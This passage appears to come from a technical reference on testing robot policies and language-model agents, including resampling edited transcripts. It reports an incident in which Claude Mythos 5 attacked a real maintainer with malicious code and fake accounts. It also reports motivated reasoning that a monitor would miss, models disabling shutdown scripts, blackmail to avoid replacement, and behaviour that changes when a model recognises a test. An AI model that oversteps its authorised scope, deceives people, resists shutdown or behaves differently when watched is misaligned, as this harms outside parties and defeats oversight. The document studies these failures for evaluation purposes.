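A newer simulator, described in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), reached a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates over 540 evaluations of six policies. But it was given the first picture and each policy's sequence of actions, so errors in the pictures it generated couldn't affect the policies' actions. *PlayWorld* (2026), which let policies interact with the simulator, reported a correlation of 0.877.

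Learned simulators can also overstate a robot's success. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to make tasks easier than they really were, and *DreamTrue* (2026) describes others that show a task being completed after a failed grasp. Automated scoring can add more errors. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), a language model gave high scores to videos in which almost nothing had moved.

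In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven learned simulators reproduce the way policies fail. Their main reference was a physics simulator, so the results don't measure how far that simulator itself differs from reality. The best learned simulator's results had a correlation with the reference of 0.597 for success rates but only 0.052 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. Rerunning the reference simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the shortfall. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs. In one learned simulator, the figure was 6%, and most of the failures happened when the robot set a block down.

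The seven simulators also gave inaccurate rates for how often policies chose a wrong target or order of steps and how often they carried out a sensible plan badly. The average error in these rates was between 16 and 34 percentage points. A tester needs accurate rates to distinguish a wrong goal from poor execution, so a learned simulator with a high correlation for success rates may still be poor for studying goals.

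The learned simulators were also weak at predicting the effects of small changes to a scene. Rotating a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut one policy's success in the reference simulator from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven learned simulators predicted any decline, and both put it at 20 percentage points.

### Changing one factor at a time

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors one at a time and tested ten models. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a newer model, ABot-M0, on the same benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points the models' success rates fell under five of the changes.

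| Change | Average loss, ten models | Smallest and largest loss | Loss for ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 19 to 91 | 31 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 | 36 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 | 18 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 | 2 |
| Wording of instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 | 13 |

Newer models lose less performance, but changes to the camera and the starting pose remain the main problems. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 98% under new lighting but 70% with a changed camera and 66% with a changed starting pose, its two weakest categories. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points under new lighting but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

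The strength of a change also affects the result. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues found that the model π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success under mild motion blur but 0.5% under strong blur. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at every blur strength.

A drop in success after the camera moves is weak evidence about a robot's goal, because the robot may be reaching for the right object but misjudging where it is. A second camera on the wrist seems to help with this. With the main camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of runs, compared with 16.8% for a version without one.

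Fei and colleagues separated the layout results into runs with extra objects and runs where the target had moved. Several models coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target moved, so they may have been heading for a particular place rather than for the target itself.

The small losses from rewording the instructions are misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions loses little when they are reworded. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision Overrides Language* that, without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs across LIBERO and π0.5 in 51.7%. Both scored only about 10% on a group of tasks that share a single scene, where the instruction is the main clue to what the robot should do.

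### Robots that repeat the trained motion

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give examples in *LIBERO-PRO* of what these models do instead. A robot had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle used to be. It still picked up the dressing when the instruction was a string of random letters.

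Fang and colleagues measured how competent this behaviour is. They kept the training scenes but asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of runs and the training task in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. A general breakdown can't explain these failures, because the robots were still skilled enough to complete the training task in most runs.

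The robot might still be seeking the familiar object, heading for a familiar place, or replaying a fixed series of movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) narrowed down these explanations by recording where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another. In a second, they left the scene alone but asked for a different object, which was not in the place where the robot had learned to pick it up. The table shows the share of runs in which the gripper closed at each place.

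| Model | Objects swapped: target's old place | New request: place for the scene's old task | New request: requested object's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% |

In the swap test, the familiar object was still in view, but five of the six models never reached for it first, so those five can't simply have been seeking it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly chose where to reach based on the scene, while π0-FAST, π0 and π0.5 mostly chose based on the instruction. A success rate wouldn't have shown this difference, because both groups failed the task.

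Heading for a place and replaying movements are harder to tell apart, since both take the gripper to the same spot from the usual starting pose. As in the detour test with the mouse, a tester could displace the arm, for example by starting it 10 cm further left. A robot that heads for the place should still close its gripper at the usual spot, while one that replays movements relative to its current position should close it 10 cm to the left. The large drops in success from new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus don't show which of the two the robots were doing, because the benchmark didn't record where the gripper went.

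A further test shows that some models do adjust their movements. When Zhang and colleagues moved targets by less than 20 cm and left the old places empty, π0-FAST reached 80% of them, so it wasn't replaying a fixed motion. It reached only 3% of targets moved more than 30 cm. The researchers suggest that such models use memory to get near a place and vision to correct the last part of the movement. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 5% of the targets moved less than 20 cm, which is more consistent with replaying a fixed motion.

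Inside the π0.5 network, the instruction can affect the robot's movements through the parts that process the picture, which link the object's name to where it appears, or through a direct route that bypasses the picture. With the objects swapped, the unaltered model reached the target in 29 of 200 runs under a strict count. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the model reached the target in 199 of 200 runs. The model had learned both to find the named object and to go to its usual place, and training never required it to favor one over the other.

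Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the effect of the picture and suppressed the direct route while the model ran. Success with swapped objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% across ten tasks, with no change to the weights. So in many of the failed runs, the robot had the skills to complete the task but used them in the wrong place, which is close to what Shah and colleagues mean by goal misgeneralization. But for a bottle of barbecue sauce, the network showed little sign of linking the name to the object, and neither change helped. The same policy can therefore make the same wrong reach either because a remembered place overrides what the robot sees or because the robot fails to recognise the target.

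### Searching for the likeliest failure

Benchmarks change factors that a researcher has chosen, and usually one at a time. A vehicle or aircraft may instead fail after a series of small disturbances, none of which would matter alone. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes as a general framework, searches a simulator for the most probable series that ends in failure. If $d_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state at that point, the search looks for

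$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(d_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in failure}.$$

Reinforcement learning can do this search. The searcher chooses the disturbances, receives a reward of $\log p(d_t\mid s_t)$ at each step, and receives a large penalty if the run ends safely. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the searcher does best by causing a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find. It doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test.

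If the objective didn't include likelihood, the search would tend to return failures too unlikely to matter much. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian if its sensor misplaces her by 5 metres, which has a probability of one in a billion. It also hits her if she speeds up slightly just as two small sensor errors occur. If these three events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, the second failure has a probability of one in a million, so it is 1,000 times as likely as the first. A search that counted only crashes would rate the two failures equally, as would a worst-case score if both disturbances were allowed.

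Lee applied the method to a prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system, which warns pilots and tells them to climb or descend. The method searched for the most likely ways a near mid-air collision could happen. Aviation researchers usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An extension of the method searches for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which also shows that those situations are solvable.

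Others have since extended the method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with a tree search, and found them more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) searched for inconsistencies in the lateral paths that an aircraft's computer predicts, and found more failures, and likelier ones, than their baseline methods did.

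The overall risk can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Ten thousand different series of disturbances that lead to failure, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, would add up to a risk of 1 in 1,000. The ranking of failures depends on the probabilities that the tester assigns to the disturbances. If large sensor errors are more common on real roads than in the simulator, the search will rank the wrong failures first.

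As with fuzzing, a tester interested in goals would have to search for a different event, such as a robot competently delivering the familiar object after someone has asked for another. The search would find the most ordinary circumstances in which the robot does the wrong task well, and the tester could then recreate them on the real robot.

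## Rerunning language-model agents under changed conditions

A language-model agent reads its instructions, writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a command line or a web search, reads the result and continues. For most of these agents, the text transcript is the only memory of the run, so a tester who saves it can restart the agent from any step. The tester can also change one sentence and leave the rest as it was. Anything the agent can reach outside the transcript, such as files, accounts and web pages, also has to be saved or simulated.

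### The five intervention points in a transcript

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a fault in its booking website and checks the repair with automated tests. The agent may be trying to repair the fault, or only to pass the tests, which it could also do by rewriting them. The table gives an example of each kind of intervention.

| Intervention point | What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
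| Starting conditions | Instructions and files at the start | The instructions forbid editing the tests |
| Mid-episode state | The transcript so far | The tester deletes the agent's plan to rewrite a test |
| Observations | Tool results | The test report shows a pass although the website is still broken |
| Dynamics | Tool behaviour and permissions | The agent can no longer save changes to the tests |
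| Reward | Statements about grading | A note says that customers will judge the repair |

The false test report can distinguish between two goals if the agent can see that the website is still broken. An agent whose only goal is to pass the tests should stop, while one whose goal is a working website should continue fixing it. Removing permission to rewrite the tests reveals less if the tester looks only at the outcome, because no agent can then change them. The tester should record whether the agent tries to rewrite them and what it does after the first refusal.

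A note about grading works by changing what the model believes, as the invented documents about graders did in the experiments on o3.

### Restarting many runs from one point

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same transcript can lead to different actions. To measure the effect of an edit, the tester makes many copies of the saved transcript, changes one item in half of them, lets every copy continue and counts how many show the behaviour. This method is called resampling. If $h$ is the saved transcript, $h'$ the edited one and $b$ the behaviour, the tester is estimating

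$$P(b\mid h')-P(b\mid h).$$

As a control, a further set of copies should receive an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place.

The rates measure different things depending on where the tester restarts the run. If the website agent restarts before it has looked at the tests, the rate measures how often it decides to rewrite them. If it restarts after writing a plan to do so, the rate measures how often it carries out the plan. This second rate could be near 100% even if the agent rarely makes such a plan.

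### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing AI models on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against people who had nothing to do with the challenge, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

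Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

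During the run, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have had an acceptable goal but a false belief, like the mouse that doesn't know its controls are reversed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by correcting the belief and rerunning the model.

Long runs become too long for a model to read at once, so the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added clarifications, including that the model was on the public internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times with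 each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs. Another model generated realistic tool results, so nothing in the reruns reached the internet.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, including runs in which it only prepared or attempted a harmful step. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section with an instruction not to attack in the heading, followed by instructions to undo what the model had already done. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

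With so few runs, the true rates are uncertain. The simplest formula for a confidence interval gives 25 out of 25 a width of zero, so a better choice is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The interval is 87% to 100% for 25 of 25 and 4% to 30% for 3 of 25. The observed difference is 88 percentage points, and a standard way of combining the two intervals puts the true difference between 66 and 96 points. The prohibition clearly had a large effect. The clarifications may have had a small effect that 25 runs would miss, since a true attack rate of 90% could still produce 25 attacks in 25 runs.

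These intervals apply only to restarts from this summary. The original runs suggest that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in roughly a fifth of attempts at the challenge. The reruns began after the model had committed to the attack, so they measure how hard it was to stop.

### Checking what the model believed

To check whether the clarifications had changed what Mythos 5 believed, Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same edited summaries to other copies of the model and asked them about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, these copies answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but copies that continued the task still attacked.

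Other models showed the same gap. Across ten models and 2,250 runs, 42% of runs continued the attack. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The other six often attacked under conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the rest.

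We can't conclude from these answers that the attacking copies knowingly harmed someone. Asking a model about harm prompts it to consider harm, which it may not do while working on a task. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. To tell inattention from indifference, a tester could ask the question partway through a run and let the copy that answered continue. If it then stopped attacking, it probably hadn't considered the harm before the question. If it correctly described the harm and still attacked, inattention would be a poor explanation.

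Mythos 5's answers also changed as it worked. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked a copy of the model about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had progressed, the more often the copy answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. New evidence doesn't explain the change. Another model judged only the tool results and found that they counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, supported a connection in one, and were neutral in six.

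Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for its answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of answers, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have one. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Mythos 5 itself was deployed in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer such reasons, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing its task, but acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

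Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that the model will do anything to complete its task. One clarification stated that the attack would not get the model any closer to its objective, and another pointed it towards permitted routes. A model that believed this and cared only about the objective should have switched to those routes. Mythos 5 may not have believed it, or it may have been following the plan in the edited summary, which still listed the attack among its next steps. This contradicted the clarifications, and the model sometimes noticed. A tester could remove the list of next steps while keeping the clarifications. If the attack rate then fell sharply, the inherited plan would explain much of the persistence.

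The prohibition needs a control too. It appeared under a prominent heading and repeated that the targets were real, so it added emphasis as well as an order. An equally prominent section that stated the facts but forbade nothing would show how much of the drop came from the order.

Anthropic explained in September 2026 that, in its other incidents, Claude models had reached the real internet during tests whose instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Because the testers had given the models this false belief, the attacks are weaker evidence about what the models were willing to do to real people. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these incidents. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the reasoning made the actions look harmless.

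### Resampling the reasoning itself

Before attacking, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. The statement may have caused the attack, or it may have been an excuse for something the model would have done anyway. Restarting the run just before the statement can help distinguish these possibilities, which reading one transcript can't settle.

Uzay Macar and colleagues developed this approach in 2025 in *Thought Branches*. They cut a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence, let the model write a new one and compared what happened when the new sentence meant something different. In one case, a model in a simulated office learns that it will be replaced and can prevent this by blackmailing someone. Models sometimes write about self-preservation before they blackmail. Replacing those sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, so the stated motive did not seem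 to drive the decision.

One replacement is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled whenever the idea came back, and recorded how hard it was to remove. Statements of a plan tended to return, but removing them had a large effect. Each time Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, a tester could remove the claim. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the claim was probably an excuse.

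Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by researchers and inserted into a model's reasoning had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced itself. Researchers also wrote the 16 clarifications, so Mythos 5 might have given more weight to facts it had discovered and recorded itself. But the prohibition was just as artificial and still stopped most of the attacks, so the model was not ignoring inserted text in general.

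### Ambiguous instructions and shutdown

An instruction may not say which of two goals matters more. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The instructions also told them to allow the shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown program and finished the problems, which looked like an attempt to keep themselves running.

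Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected instead that conflicting instructions caused the resistance, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They found a misguided attempt in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. All three also complied when the researchers removed the conflict by asking them to shut down immediately.

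Under the original instructions, a goal of finishing the problems and a goal of continuing to run would both lead a model to disable the shutdown program. The clarified instructions distinguish the two because they remove the reason to resist only for a model with the first goal. A model with a weak goal of continuing to run could still follow a clear order, so the result is mainly evidence against a strong one. The immediate shutdown also helps because there was no unfinished task to explain resistance, had any occurred.

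Ambiguity doesn't explain every case. Later in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. How often they did so depended on how clear the instruction was and on whether the prompt mentioned self-preservation. The models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there. The tester should therefore vary the instruction's position, as with a reward stated in the prompt, and also its wording before drawing a conclusion about motives.

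### A hundred invented scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to reach an authorised target, and the researchers recorded whether the model went on to attack an outsider. The table shows how often eight models reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code. For runs that did not reach it, the table lists the main explanation found in the models' reasoning.

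| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
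| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or not allowed, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. A score of zero can come from a lack of opportunity or skill, so a tester who wants to learn about a model's goals has to make the forbidden route easy enough for the model to take. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

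Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so the percentages are less certain than the number of runs suggests. If Mythos 5's 500 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 10 points. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1% under the first assumption and 3% under the second.

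Broader tests had not revealed the difference between Mythos 5, the top model in the table, and the older Opus 4.8. In its documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable.

### Agents that recognise a test

Every intervention in this reference assumes the agent responds to the situation it has been shown. A language model may also respond to being tested. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would avoid in the real world, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual, which it may do when it thinks someone is checking its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend).

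Järviniemi and colleagues measured both suspicions in the 100 scenarios by reading the models' reasoning. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that it engaged in such activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

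Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The 2% figure may understate how often the model recognised the test, since it could have suspected one without writing that down, and the 45% figure may be too high because the question itself could have prompted the idea.

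Some settings look more artificial than others. Models examined websites' security certificates and questioned whether a program was making up the replies. In the reruns of the July incident, only 9% of Mythos 5's runs included speculation about whether its tool results were simulated, and models generally raised this possibility less often than in the invented scenarios. A saved transcript from a real run may be more convincing because it contains a long, consistent history. GPT-6 Astra expressed so much suspicion even in the reruns that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

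*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes simulated research tasks that models could not reliably tell from records of real use. The researchers varied conditions such as how much freedom the agent had and whether it faced replacement. But a real computer system can also reveal that an agent is being tested. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an experiment from the same month in which an agent inside a closed-off test system worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its operators.

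It is harder to establish whether recognising a test causes better behaviour. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. After reading transcripts, they think recognition may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models in the reruns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or recognition accounts for the change.

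To settle the disagreement, the tester has to change whether the model recognises the test. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would not be enough, because a model that thinks carefully about its situation may be more likely to notice both the test and the harm. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI altered models' reasoning about whether they were being evaluated. They found that awareness of a test made models less likely to break rules covertly, and that unawareness made them more likely to. Recognition can therefore improve behaviour, but we can't infer much about the size of the effect in Opus 5.5 from one set of models and tests. Resampling could measure it more directly. The tester would restart Opus 5.5's runs just before it first mentions a test, and remove the suspicion each time it returns.

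Models also suspect a simulation when there isn't one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in the company's internal use of a model. They recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, because Mythos 5 used the same justification when its target was a real person.
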